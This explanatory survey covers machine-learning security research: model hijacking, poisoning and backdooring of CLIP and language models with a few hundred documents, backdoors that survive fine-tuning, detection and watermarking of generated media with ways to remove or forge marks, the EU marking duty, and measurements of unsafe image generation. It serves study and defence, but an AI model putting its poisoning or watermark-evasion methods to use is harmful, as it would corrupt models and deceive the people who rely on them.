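A backdoor usually forces a model to give one answer chosen by the attacker. In *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (2021), Salem, Backes and Zhang, all then at CISPA, made a model perform a complete second task.

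The attacker assigns each class of the hidden task to one of the model's classes. On the hospital's website, for example, "melanoma", "harmless mole" and "anything else" might each stand for a different person. The attacker uploads a photo of a face, reads the diagnosis and translates it into a name.

Portraits would stand out in a collection of skin photographs, so the attacker has to disguise them. The team built a network called the Camouflager, which makes a picture look roughly like the model's normal training pictures but keeps the features that the hidden task needs. The attacker disguises the poisoned training pictures and, later, every query. The model's outputs for undisguised pictures from the hidden task are more or less random, so its owner would not discover the task just by testing the model on such pictures.

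The face task in these experiments was to sort celebrity portraits into eight groups by make-up, smile and open mouth.

| Model's own task | Hidden task | Accuracy on own task | Change from clean model | Accuracy on hidden task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Digits | 89.2% | −0.5 points | 99% |
| Faces | Digits | 81.6% | +1.2 points | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 85.9% | −3.8 points | 73.7% |
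| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 84.2% | +3.8 points | Under 60% |

Digits are easy to hide because they look nothing like photographs, so the model can separate the two tasks. Faces have more in common with CIFAR-10 pictures, so the team had to train the Camouflager to move the disguised picture's features away from those of the picture it imitates. Without this step, the hidden face task reached only 65.7% on the CIFAR-10 model, compared with 80% when the faces were not disguised.

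Hijacking a model took a lot of poisoned data. For the CIFAR-10 model, the team added 40,000 disguised pictures to the 50,000 real ones, making up 44% of the combined set. For digits, 17% was enough. For faces, reducing the share to 28% lowered accuracy on the hidden task from 73.7% to 63.2%. The hospital's supplier, with a tenth of the data, would have less than the smallest share tested.

An autoencoder reduced accuracy on the hidden tasks almost to the level of guessing, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on its own task by about 40 percentage points. Rejecting queries whose answers had unusually high or low confidence would also have blocked many honest customers, because confidence was similar for clean and disguised pictures. However, the disguised pictures have visible flaws that someone inspecting the training data might notice.

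According to the paper, attackers might hijack a model to avoid paying to run their own, or to make someone else appear responsible for an illegal or unethical service. At the time, Google charged between 0.11 and 2.44 dollars an hour to host a model in Europe, or roughly 80 to 1,760 dollars a month. That saving would hardly justify the trouble for most attackers, so shifting the blame seems the more serious risk.

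The hidden task also couldn't have more classes than the original one. Sending each picture twice to get around this limit had a success rate below 30%. *CAMH* (2024) presents a hijacking method without this limit.

### Sheep that turn into aeroplanes

Some attacks need much less poisoned data. Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, attacked CLIP, a model that gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings. An image search engine can use these embeddings to find the pictures closest to a user's words. Five of the seven authors were at CISPA, the others at the universities of Lausanne and Birmingham.

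The team fine-tuned a trained CLIP model, which means they trained it further on new data, and included captions about sheep paired with pictures of aeroplanes. This attack needs no special trigger, because it affects any ordinary search for sheep. In a second dataset, they paired captions about boats with pictures of dogs.

| | Sheep to aeroplanes | Boats to dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share of the training data | 0.08% (125 pairs) | 0.24% (1,420 pairs) |
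| Wrong picture among the first ten results, before | 20% | 12% |
| Wrong picture among the first ten results, after | 94% | 52% |
| Average position of the first wrong picture, before | 51 | 123 |
| Average position of the first wrong picture, after | 2 | 15 |

The attack barely changed overall search quality. In the sheep experiment, the right picture was among the first ten results 96.8% of the time, compared with 97.1% for a clean model. An average over all subjects barely reflects a failure on one of them, but a user who searches for sheep and gets aeroplanes will notice at once, so in that respect the attack is less stealthy than a backdoor.

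Both defences that Yang and colleagues tried worked well. The first filters the data before training, using another CLIP model to measure how well each caption fits its picture. Clean pairs had distances of around 0.75 and poisoned pairs around 0.85, so the team discarded everything above 0.80. The highest-ranked aeroplane then fell back from second place to 49th on average.

The second defence is to fine-tune the poisoned model again on clean data. After 50 training steps, the share of searches for sheep that returned an aeroplane in the first ten results fell from 94% to 3%.

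These defences suit this attack. The filter depends on poisoned captions not matching their pictures, and on having a clean model to detect the mismatch. Yang and colleagues expect more advanced attacks to follow.

### Can attackers get enough data into the training set?

The usual objection to this research is that real attackers rarely control enough of the data. A large supplier, or one of several institutions training a model together, could poison 17% of a training set, but a stranger on the internet could not.

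Poisoning even a tiny percentage of a large language model's training data looks impractical. Earlier studies often assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the text. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, so 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in later experiments. If an attacker always needed the same percentage, larger models should be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to write more.

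Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this reasoning in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They worked mainly at Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and none was at CISPA. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Larger models got more clean text, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

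Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. When perplexity rose by 50, the text was visibly damaged.

With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The amount of clean text made little difference. Larger models are trained on more of it, but they also learn from fewer examples, and clean text without the trigger does little to counteract the poisoned documents.

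The result also held for attacks that did not aim to produce gibberish. In a smaller experiment, the trigger made a Pythia model switch from English to German, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The team also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. For Llama, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

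These experiments considerably weaken the objection for language models, but they leave several gaps:

- The models trained from scratch learned only a harmless behaviour. The harmful backdoors came from fine-tuning, where an attacker usually has less opportunity to add data than on the public web.
- Thirteen billion parameters is small beside the leading commercial models. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern continues as models grow.
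- The team didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the safety training that follows. Earlier evidence on this is mixed, and part of it comes from backdoors that researchers built to study deceptive models.

The poisoned documents were also easy to recognise because they contained hundreds of random tokens in a row. A basic quality filter would probably remove them, so an attacker would need more natural text, and nobody knows whether 250 documents of such text would be enough.

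An attacker still has to get the documents into the training set, unlike someone who plants text for a model to read while it is in use. Anthropic considers access to the training data the main obstacle, and notes that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. According to an earlier estimate that Souly and colleagues cite, an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical training collection. That 0.27% is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model.

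Checking documents by hand would not help much. If the 260 billion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, a developer who read 100,000 of them at random would have a 9% chance of finding any of the 250.

The near-constant number of poisoned examples may not apply to other kinds of model. When Yang and colleagues cut one of their datasets to a quarter of its size and kept the poisoned share at 0.24%, the attack worked about as well with a quarter as many poisoned pairs. The percentage may matter more for these models, or the larger attack may have used more poisoned pairs than necessary.

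### Hidden behaviour that spreads

Two other studies with CISPA authors found that planting a behaviour without side effects is harder than just planting it. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023), Wu, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion so that a harmless prompt such as "a photo of a cat" produced a hateful meme. The researchers were at CISPA, Netflix Eyeline Studios and NetApp.

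Twenty poisoned examples were enough in every case, and five were enough in some. These numbers are not comparable with the 250 documents, because here the attacker fine-tunes the model and chooses all the fine-tuning data. This could happen when a company downloads a model from a public website or hires a contractor to adapt one.

But the memes also appeared in response to other prompts, especially prompts for similar things. Poisoning the prompt "cat" could also affect "dog", which would soon reveal the attack. The team reduced this spread by also training the model to respond normally to one similar prompt. For one meme, this cut the loss of general image quality by 82% compared with the basic attack.

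Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *The Ripple Effect*, found a similar problem in the language models BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5. The attacker publishes a model with a backdoor for one task, and users adapt it to their own tasks. The lead author, Rui Zhang, is at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, and has coauthors at CISPA and the software company Flexera.

In one experiment, the team poisoned 1% of a set of film reviews so that the word "Trump" made a model call any review negative. The trigger worked almost every time, and accuracy on clean reviews stayed within about one percentage point of the original. The team then used the backdoored BERT model to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 subjects. It put 6% of the entries under "animal" without the trigger and 99.88% with it.

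The team measured such shifts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *P*(*k*) ln(*P*(*k*)/*Q*(*k*)),

where *P*(*k*) and *Q*(*k*) are the shares of triggered and clean texts that the model puts in class *k*. If the trigger had no effect, *D* would be 0. Here it was 2.79, almost all of it from the "animal" class. Users adapted only a small final part of the model and left the rest unchanged, which probably helped the backdoor to survive.

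A user who sees a model classify politicians as animals has good reason to distrust it. Zhang and colleagues also showed how an attacker could reduce such errors, by training the model on many other text tasks in which the trigger is not supposed to change the output. Defenders therefore can't rely on these errors to reveal a backdoor.

### Finding and removing backdoors in 2026

Defences for language models can examine the training data, the finished model or each input. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes an earlier defence that reduced the success of five attacks by more than 40% on average and lowered accuracy by about 1%. That defence was tested only on BERT and an older type of network. The study also describes BITE, an attack that uses several ordinary words as triggers instead of one fixed trigger. As with the changing patches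 in pictures, a defender has no single odd feature to search for.

*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can also survive defences that filter the training data. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) says nobody yet knows how to effectively remove backdoors that deployed models learned during fine-tuning. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, published a month later, proposes a way to remove them even when the defender doesn't know the trigger.

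More training on clean data repaired CLIP within 50 steps, but in the Pythia experiments it weakened the language-switching backdoor only slowly, at a rate that depended on how the attacker had mixed in the poisoned data. In both cases the researchers knew what they had planted, so they could test whether it was gone, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't run that test.

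## Can generated images, audio and text be recognised?

Most people can't tell generated media from real media. For *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, Frank (2023), who was at Ruhr University Bochum and had co-authors at CISPA, surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China. Participants rated images, audio and texts as made by a human or a machine, and most were guessing. In all three countries and for all three media, they tended to take generated items for human work. Their answers depended partly on how much they trusted other people, how carefully they reflected and how familiar they said they were with deepfakes, which are generated media that imitate real people or events.

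Generators have improved since 2023, so people are unlikely to be better at recognising their output now. Software can look for traces that a generator leaves by accident, or for a signal that its developer deliberately added.

### Traces that generators leave by accident

No two camera sensors are exactly alike, so each camera leaves its own faint noise pattern in its photographs. Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018) found in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* that each GAN also leaves its own pattern in the images it generates, which researchers call the model's fingerprint.

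Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, trained a neural network to recognise such fingerprints. Fritz was at CISPA, Yu and Davis were at the University of Maryland, and Yu was also at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. The network learned from 100,000 real photographs and 100,000 images from each of four GANs. It correctly identified which of these five sources a new image came from 99.4% of the time for faces and 98.6% for bedrooms. The method of Marra and colleagues reached 86.6% for faces and 67.8% for bedrooms, and guessing would be right 20% of the time.

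The fingerprints differed even between copies of the same GAN. The team trained ten copies on the same photographs, changing only the random values from which the parameters started. For faces, the network still identified which copy had made an image, or that it was a real photograph, 99.1% of the time. Training ends with different parameters each time, so two equally good models generate images slightly differently.

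Small changes to the pictures reduced the network's accuracy to about the level of guessing, which is 9.1% with eleven possible sources. On the face pictures, accuracy was 9.1% after the team added noise and 8.8% after JPEG compression. Compression is a serious problem because many websites compress every picture that users upload.

Further training on altered pictures raised accuracy to 93% for noise and 88% for compression. But the team assumed that the defender knew which kind of change to expect. When they combined several changes at random, accuracy recovered only to 73%.

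### Pictures from generators the detector has never seen

A network that chooses among five known sources cannot correctly label a picture from a sixth. A more useful detector would separate real pictures from generated ones, whatever model made them.

Sha, Li and colleagues (2022) tested detection on images generated from text prompts in *DE-FAKE*. Three of the four authors were at CISPA. They trained their detectors on 20,000 real photographs and 20,000 images that Stable Diffusion had made from the photographs' captions, then tested them on images from other generators.

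The simpler of the two detectors used only the image. It was 91% accurate on Stable Diffusion but only about 52% accurate on an open reimplementation of OpenAI's DALL·E 2, where guessing would give 50%. The second detector converted both the image and its prompt into CLIP embeddings and passed them to a small classifier. It was 96% accurate on Stable Diffusion and 91% accurate on the DALL·E 2 reimplementation.

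Text helps identify generated images because a photograph usually contains things its caption doesn't mention, such as a car parked behind the dog the caption describes. A generated picture is made from a prompt and contains less beyond it, so its embedding tends to be closer to the text's.

Someone who spreads a fake picture is unlikely to publish the prompt. For such cases, Sha and colleagues had a captioning program write a description. Using these descriptions instead of the prompts reduced accuracy from 89% to 84% on pictures from GLIDE, another generator. On a small set of 100 artworks, the detector that used text was right 69% of the time, slightly less often than the detector that used only the picture.

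As with membership inference, even 91% accuracy is too low for searching large collections. If only 100 of 10,000 pictures are generated, a detector that is 91% accurate on both generated and real pictures will find 91 of the generated ones and wrongly flag about 900 real photographs.

Critics of passive detection say that detectors fail on each new generation of models, and *DE-FAKE* supports this. It also tested the best earlier detector, which had been 95% accurate on a GAN it had not been trained on. The detector's accuracy was 50% on all four text-to-image generators, because it had learned to recognise the flaws of older models and the new ones worked differently.

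Fritz's study for the European Commission, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (2026), also calls passive detection brittle. A detector that looks for one flaw fails when the next model no longer produces that flaw, and slight blurring or noise may be enough to make detection fail. Fritz still considers such detectors necessary because people who want to deceive others will remove or avoid any deliberate mark.

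### Detecting machine-written text

Generated text can be recognised by its choice of words. A language model writes by choosing likely tokens, so another language model can usually predict its text easily. One kind of detector computes a language model's average loss on the text and treats a low value as a sign of machine writing. Attackers use the same quantity for membership inference. Another kind of detector is a classifier trained on examples of human and machine writing. *MGTBench*, a CISPA benchmark presented at ACM CCS in 2024, compares both kinds on the same texts.

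Human-written text can also have a low loss. A standard rental contract is easy to predict because all such contracts are alike, and a famous speech is because the model has seen it in training. A detector that relies on the loss alone could flag both as machine-written. Conversely, a user may evade the detector by asking a chatbot for unusual wording or rewriting its answer by hand. It is therefore risky for a teacher to accuse a student based on such a score.

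### Building a fingerprint into the model

Developers can avoid some of these problems by giving a model a fingerprint they choose. In *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models* (2020), Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues put the fingerprint into the training data. Three of the four authors, including Fritz, were at CISPA.

They first trained one network to hide a string of 100 bits in a picture and another, the decoder, to read it back. They hid the same string in every training picture and then trained a GAN on those pictures without changing the training program. The pictures that the GAN produced also contained the string. The decoder read at least 98% of the bits correctly in all but one of the reported cases, and 93% in that one. With two older methods of hiding data in JPEG files, only 51% and 53% of the bits read from the GAN's pictures were correct, about as many as by chance.

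A picture without the fingerprint should match each bit with a probability of one half. The probability that it matches at least *k* of the 100 bits by chance is therefore

*P* = Σ C(100, *i*) / 2¹⁰⁰,

where *i* runs from *k* to 100 and C(100, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* bits out of 100. For 60 matching bits, *P* is 2.8%. For 75 bits it is about 1 in 3.5 million, and for 93 bits it is about 10⁻²⁰.

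Yu and colleagues suggest the usual scientific threshold of 5%, which a picture meets with 59 matching bits. That is too low a bar for a large website, because about 44,000 of every million real pictures would meet it by chance. Requiring 75 matching bits would reduce the expected number to less than one and still catch most fingerprinted pictures, since they match on far more bits.

The fingerprint hardly affected picture quality. On one face dataset, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real pictures rose only from 14.1 to 14.4. The fingerprint also helps developers who publish their models, because it is in the parameters and there is no separate marking step that users who download the model could switch off.

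The method depends on an honest developer, however, because someone who trains a model to deceive people won't fingerprint it. Giving each customer a different fingerprint would also require a new training run for each, which is impractical for a large model.

### How a watermark test adds up weak evidence

A watermark can also be added to each output as the model generates it. A common method for text uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the possible next tokens into a green list and a red list. The chatbot slightly favours green tokens, while a human writer, who doesn't know the lists, uses them only as often as chance would suggest. Anyone with the key can check for the watermark by counting green tokens, without access to the language model.

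This method is difficult to transfer to image autoregressive models because the detector has to convert the finished picture back into tokens. In *BitMark for Infinity*, Kerner, Meintz and colleagues (2025) tested this conversion on Infinity, a fast text-to-image model. Only 2.4% of the recovered tokens matched the originals, but 77% of the bits that make up the tokens did. The team, all at CISPA and including Boenisch and Dziedzic, therefore put the watermark into the bits.

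BitMark divides short bit sequences into green and red ones. Before Infinity chooses each bit, BitMark adds a small bonus δ to the score of the bit that would complete a green sequence. If the scores of the green and red bits are *g* and *r*, the probability of choosing the green one becomes

*P*(green) = e^(*g* + δ) / (e^(*g* + δ) + e^*r*).

With δ = 2, the value the team chose, a bit that was equally likely to be red or green becomes green 88% of the time. If the model gave the red bit a probability of 99%, the green bit's probability rises to only 7%. The watermark therefore mostly changes bits that matter little to the picture.

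To test a picture, the detector counts the green sequences. If half of all sequences are green, *T* is the number tested and *C* the number of green ones, the test computes

*z* = (*C* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4).

This is the surplus of green sequences, measured in standard deviations. If 52% of the sequences in a picture are green, the surplus is too small to notice in a short sample.

| Sequences tested | Green | *z* | Probability of so many by chance |
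|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 | 0.4 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 520 | 1.3 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,200 | 4.0 | About 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 52,000 | 12.6 | About 6 × 10⁻³⁷ |

The surplus grows in proportion to *T*, but chance variation grows only with the square root of *T*. Dataset inference combines weak signals from many paragraphs in the same way. In one of the team's experiments, watermarked pictures had an average of 57.6% green sequences and a *z* of 87.8, compared with an average *z* of 0.2 for pictures without a watermark.

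The probabilities in the table are calculated as if the sequences behaved like independent coin tosses, but sequences in a real picture don't quite behave that way. With independent tosses, a *z* threshold of 2.3 would give a false positive rate of 1%. In one of the team's tests, the threshold for that rate was 6.8. A developer should therefore set the threshold by testing many real pictures, and shouldn't quote the theoretical probability as the chance of a false accusation.

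### Removing, inheriting and forging watermarks

Kerner and colleagues then tried to remove BitMark by altering watermarked pictures. The table gives the share of these pictures that the detector still recognised at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Change to the picture | Still recognised |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 100% |
| Added noise | 99.6% |
| Random crop to 70% | 98.8% |
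| Regeneration with a diffusion model | 91.6% |
| Repeated repainting of random areas | 89.0% |
| Rotation by up to 20 degrees | 99.9% |
| Rotation by up to 180 degrees | 20.1% |

These results are much better than those of the passive detector of 2018, which did no better than chance after JPEG compression. Rotation is a weakness, but software can estimate a picture's angle and correct it before the test. The repainting attack took more than 12 minutes per picture and replaced most visual details.

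The watermark also spreads to models trained on watermarked pictures. After the team fine-tuned two models on 1,000 such pictures, the detector recognised 99.7% of the pictures generated by one, a second copy of Infinity, and 98.9% of those generated by the other, Stable Diffusion 2.1. Kerner and colleagues designed BitMark partly to spread in this way, because developers want to keep generated pictures out of their training data. A model that repeatedly learns from such pictures gets worse, which researchers call model collapse.

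For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether a picture comes from Infinity or from a model that learned from Infinity. But the watermark could point to the wrong company, which matters a great deal to someone who wants to know who made the picture. A false positive rate of 1% is also harmless when a developer is discarding training pictures, but it would be far too high for accusing photographers of faking pictures.

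Watermarking methods for diffusion models often put the watermark in the random noise from which the picture is generated. Tree-Ring, for example, puts a pattern of rings in this noise, and its detector runs the generation backwards to estimate the original noise. Fritz points out that neural networks can easily learn this pattern. A newer method, the PRC watermark, uses a new pattern for each picture, so pictures keep their variety and the watermark is harder to spot.

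An attacker may also want to add a watermark. A politician could put a company's watermark on a genuine, embarrassing photograph and then dismiss it as generated. According to Fritz, forgers often don't need the secret key, because they can train a substitute model on marked and unmarked pictures. A watermark that tolerates many edits is also easier to abuse, since it still looks valid after someone changes what the picture shows.

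Fritz sees no clear winner among the watermarking methods and expects the contest between attackers and defenders to continue. He finds it hard to imagine a watermark that would survive every attempt to redraw a picture with another generative model. Researchers also lack common benchmarks and have little experience of how people attack watermarks in practice.

### Proving that real media are real

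Another response to the failure of detectors is to prove where genuine photographs come from. The camera computes a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. It then uses a private key stored in the camera to sign the hash together with details such as the time and place. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The start-up Truepic and the chip maker Qualcomm have built such a system for smartphones.

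The security of these signatures depends on cryptography, so a better image generator does not make them easier to forge. An AI company can sign its generated pictures in the same way. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others have developed a common standard, C2PA, for both uses.

Fritz lists several weaknesses of C2PA:

- A signature shows who made a statement about a picture, but the standard doesn't require anyone to check that the statement is true.
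- The standard accepts signatures from expired or even revoked certificates.
- The extra data often exceed 10 kilobytes, and many websites delete them to save space.
- Checking a signature may require contacting a company's server, which can reveal who is looking at which picture.

A simpler alternative called SEAL publishes the public keys through the internet's domain name system, so nobody has to ask a central company.

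Neither standard can do much about a person who photographs a generated picture on a screen, because the camera would correctly sign the photograph as its own. Most genuine photographs also have no signature today, so a missing signature doesn't show whether a picture is real. Signatures are most useful to a newsroom that controls its own cameras, and they help least with an old photograph forwarded in a group chat.

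### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. The methods must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems, as far as this is technically feasible.

This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. A later regulation, which Ball (2026) describes in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, gave systems already on the EU market four more months. That period ended on 2 December, as iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported. Those who use AI systems to make deepfakes have a separate duty to disclose them. That disclosure duty took effect in August, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*.

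Fritz's study was part of the preparation for a voluntary code that explains how companies can comply. The duty is binding whether or not a company signs the code, as the law firm MLGTS points out. When the code came out in June, the Commission and the AI Board still had to assess it before companies could rely on it, according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained*.

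Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that no single method is good enough for most content. Companies that sign the code must therefore combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark for images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs. The watermark is meant to remain when a website deletes the metadata. Companies must also test their marks against attacks and ordinary changes, which for audio include altering the pitch and re-recording the sound from a loudspeaker.

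Plain text can't carry metadata, so the code requires only a watermark, and only for texts longer than 200 tokens. It warns that the watermark may be less reliable in these than in very long texts. The *z* formula shows why. Suppose a watermark raises the share of green tokens from 50% to 60%. In a text of 50 tokens, *z* is only 1.4, and about 8% of human texts would score at least that high. With 200 tokens, *z* is 2.8, which about 1 in 430 human texts would reach. That could still lead to about 23 false accusations among 10,000 honest essays.

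CISPA researchers worked on this problem before chatbots became popular. In 2021, Sahar Abdelnabi and Fritz published a method for hiding data in text, according to CISPA. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that in August 2026 Anthropic explained how it would mark Claude's text and experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

Companies that sign the code must also offer a way to check for their marks, normally for free. They may limit the check for plain-text watermarks to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, for as long as the results are unreliable. Ball objects that someone who receives a picture can learn nothing from a hidden mark unless they can use a detector. At present, they may also have to guess which company's detector to try. Under the code, companies have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together.

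An attacker with access to a public detector can keep altering a picture until the detector no longer recognises it as generated. BitMark avoids this problem because its developers assume that only the model's owner can run the test. Bontcheva and colleagues recommend limiting the number of queries, which slows such attacks, but attackers could spread their queries over many accounts, as with model stealing.

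People who run a published model on their own computers can avoid a watermark like BitMark even more easily, by leaving out the step that adds it. Fritz expects authorities to need passive detectors for unmarked pictures. But the code makes such detectors optional, because Bontcheva and colleagues judged them not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

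## How have CISPA researchers measured the misuse of generative models?

A watermark or detector can show that a picture came from a generator, but not whether the picture is harmful. Since 2023, Yang Zhang's group at CISPA has measured how often image generators and chatbots produce hateful, violent or fraudulent material, and how much of it moderation software detects.

The researchers collect large numbers of prompts, outputs or whole applications and define what content counts as harmful. They label a sample by hand, then either train a classifier on it or use an existing one. They run the classifier on everything else and calculate the percentage it flags. That percentage depends on what they collected, how they defined harm and how often the classifier is wrong.

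It also depends on whether people agree about what is harmful. The usual measure of agreement is kappa,

κ = (*P* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*),

where *P* is the share of items on which the labellers agree and *Pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two people each call 30% of pictures unsafe, they will agree on 58% by chance. Agreement on 79% then gives a kappa of 0.5, which is about what the CISPA teams reached when they labelled pictures.

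### Unsafe Diffusion

*Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested four freely available image generators: Stable Diffusion, the related Latent Diffusion, DALL·E mini and an open reimplementation of DALL·E 2. All the authors were at CISPA except Savvas Zannettou of Delft University of Technology, who also co-wrote two of the later studies.

To identify types of unsafe pictures, the team switched off Stable Diffusion's safety filter and gave the model 4,047 prompts. The prompts came from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist posts, and Lexica, a public gallery of Stable Diffusion pictures and their prompts. An existing detector flagged 4,840 of the resulting 12,141 pictures as unsafe. The team sorted these into 16 groups by similarity, examined ten pictures from each and arrived at five categories: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political.

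Three authors then labelled 800 pictures, and the team used 60% of them to train a classifier. It labelled 90% of the rest correctly. It missed 22% of the unsafe pictures, and 13% of the pictures it flagged were safe. Misses lower the count of unsafe pictures and false flags raise it, so the total can be roughly right even when many individual labels are wrong.

For the main test, each generator made three pictures for each of 1,434 prompts. The table gives the share that the classifier flagged as unsafe.

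| Prompts | Number of prompts | Stable Diffusion | Latent Diffusion | DALL·E 2 reimplementation | DALL·E mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic sentences from 4chan | 500 | 18.1% | 22.0% | 7.7% | 15.5% |
| Lexica, found with unsafe keywords | 404 | 39.3% | 24.8% | 13.6% | 33.3% |
| Written by the team to provoke unsafe pictures | 30 | 68.9% | 30.0% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Captions of everyday photographs | 500 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
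| All | 1,434 | 18.9% | 15.5% | 7.2% | 16.6% |

Across all models and prompts, 14.6% of the pictures were unsafe. That average depends heavily on the mix of prompts. It would be 22% without the harmless captions, and 24% if each of the four prompt sets counted equally. If one prompt in 100 on a real service resembled the Lexica set and the rest resembled the captions, the share would be about 0.8%, and most of the flagged pictures would come from harmless prompts, although some of those would be false alarms. Qu and colleagues chose harmful prompts to measure the worst case, so 14.6% is not an estimate of what ordinary users saw.

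The choice of prompts also affects the ranking. Stable Diffusion had the highest share overall but came first on only one of the four sets, Lexica, whose prompts people had written for Stable Diffusion. The team had also picked the 500 sentences from 4chan because Stable Diffusion's pictures matched them well. Prompts collected from DALL·E mini's users might have put DALL·E mini first.

The share of unsafe images also depends on how "unsafe" is defined. Political pictures were Stable Diffusion's largest unsafe category, at 5.8% of its output, and one of the Lexica prompts asks only for a smiling Donald Trump holding green emeralds. Without this category, Stable Diffusion's unsafe share would fall to between 13.1% and 18.9%, since some political pictures were also unsafe for another reason.

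The team traced the problem to the training data, where the classifier flagged between 3.5% and 5.8% of the pictures. Three quarters of the flagged pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data were political. A model probably needs to have seen violent pictures to draw them well. But the training data don't explain why some models did worse than others, since DALL·E mini had the smallest share of hateful training pictures but produced the most hateful output.

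Qu and colleagues suggest that the models differed in how well they understood the prompts. Pictures from the DALL·E 2 reimplementation matched the harmful prompts least, according to an automatic measure of similarity. The reimplementation may therefore have produced a low share of unsafe pictures partly because it often failed to draw what the user asked for.

### Hateful memes

The team also tested whether someone could use a generator to produce hateful memes, which are pictures that people copy and alter to attack a person or group. When the team typed in the names of 20 popular memes, DALL·E mini reproduced four, one of them hateful, and the other three generators reproduced none.

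The researchers then gave Stable Diffusion examples of two memes, an antisemitic caricature and the cartoon frog Pepe. They used three known image-editing methods to make new versions aimed at particular politicians, countries or organisations. Two authors checked 300 of the results and counted a picture as a success if it kept the meme's typical features and clearly showed the target.

The best method succeeded 24 times out of 100, and the other two succeeded 9 and 10 times. With 100 pictures per method, the margin of error on the 24% is about 8 percentage points. A much lower rate would still be enough for an abuser, who can throw away the failures. Adapting the model took about 15 minutes on a powerful server, and the model could then produce any number of pictures.

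The team's own classifier was right 90% of the time on a mixed collection of pictures, but it flagged only 19 of the 43 successful memes.

Qu and colleagues propose three measures: removing unsafe pictures from the training data, blocking harmful prompts, and checking each picture before the user sees it. They tested the second by dropping every prompt that contained one of 66 keywords, which lowered the share of unsafe pictures from 14.6% to 9.3%. However, they had used the same keywords to search Lexica for prompts, so the test was unusually easy. Someone who runs a published model on their own computer can also switch such filters off, as with watermarks.

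Qu therefore also wants filters on the platforms where the pictures circulate. She told idw that there has to be a trade-off between freedom and security, but that strict regulation makes sense to keep such pictures from spreading widely on mainstream platforms.

### Do image filters work?

Two of these proposals rely on classifiers that recognise unsafe images. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight such classifiers. Five were conventional, including Stable Diffusion's filter, and three used language models that also accept images as input, including OpenAI's GPT-4V.

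The team collected 5,815 pictures from the web and 7,117 generated ones from Lexica, using 158 keywords for 11 categories in OpenAI's content policy. After discarding unclear pictures, they had 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe ones. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

GPT-4V had the best overall score, 0.71. The classifiers averaged close to 0.8 on sexual and shocking pictures, but on hateful pictures the best score was only 0.53, from a conventional classifier called Q16, and GPT-4V scored 0.42.

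| On hateful pictures | Q16 | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful pictures missed | 30.6% | 14.4% |
| Harmless pictures wrongly flagged | 16.6% | 42.5% |

Together, these error rates and the F1 scores imply that about 16% of the test pictures were hateful. Out of 100 pictures, GPT-4V would find 14 of the 16 hateful ones and wrongly flag 36 of the 84 harmless ones. It scored worse than Q16 because it raised more false alarms, but it missed fewer than half as many hateful pictures. A platform might still prefer GPT-4V if its staff review every flagged picture, but perhaps not if it deletes flagged pictures automatically.

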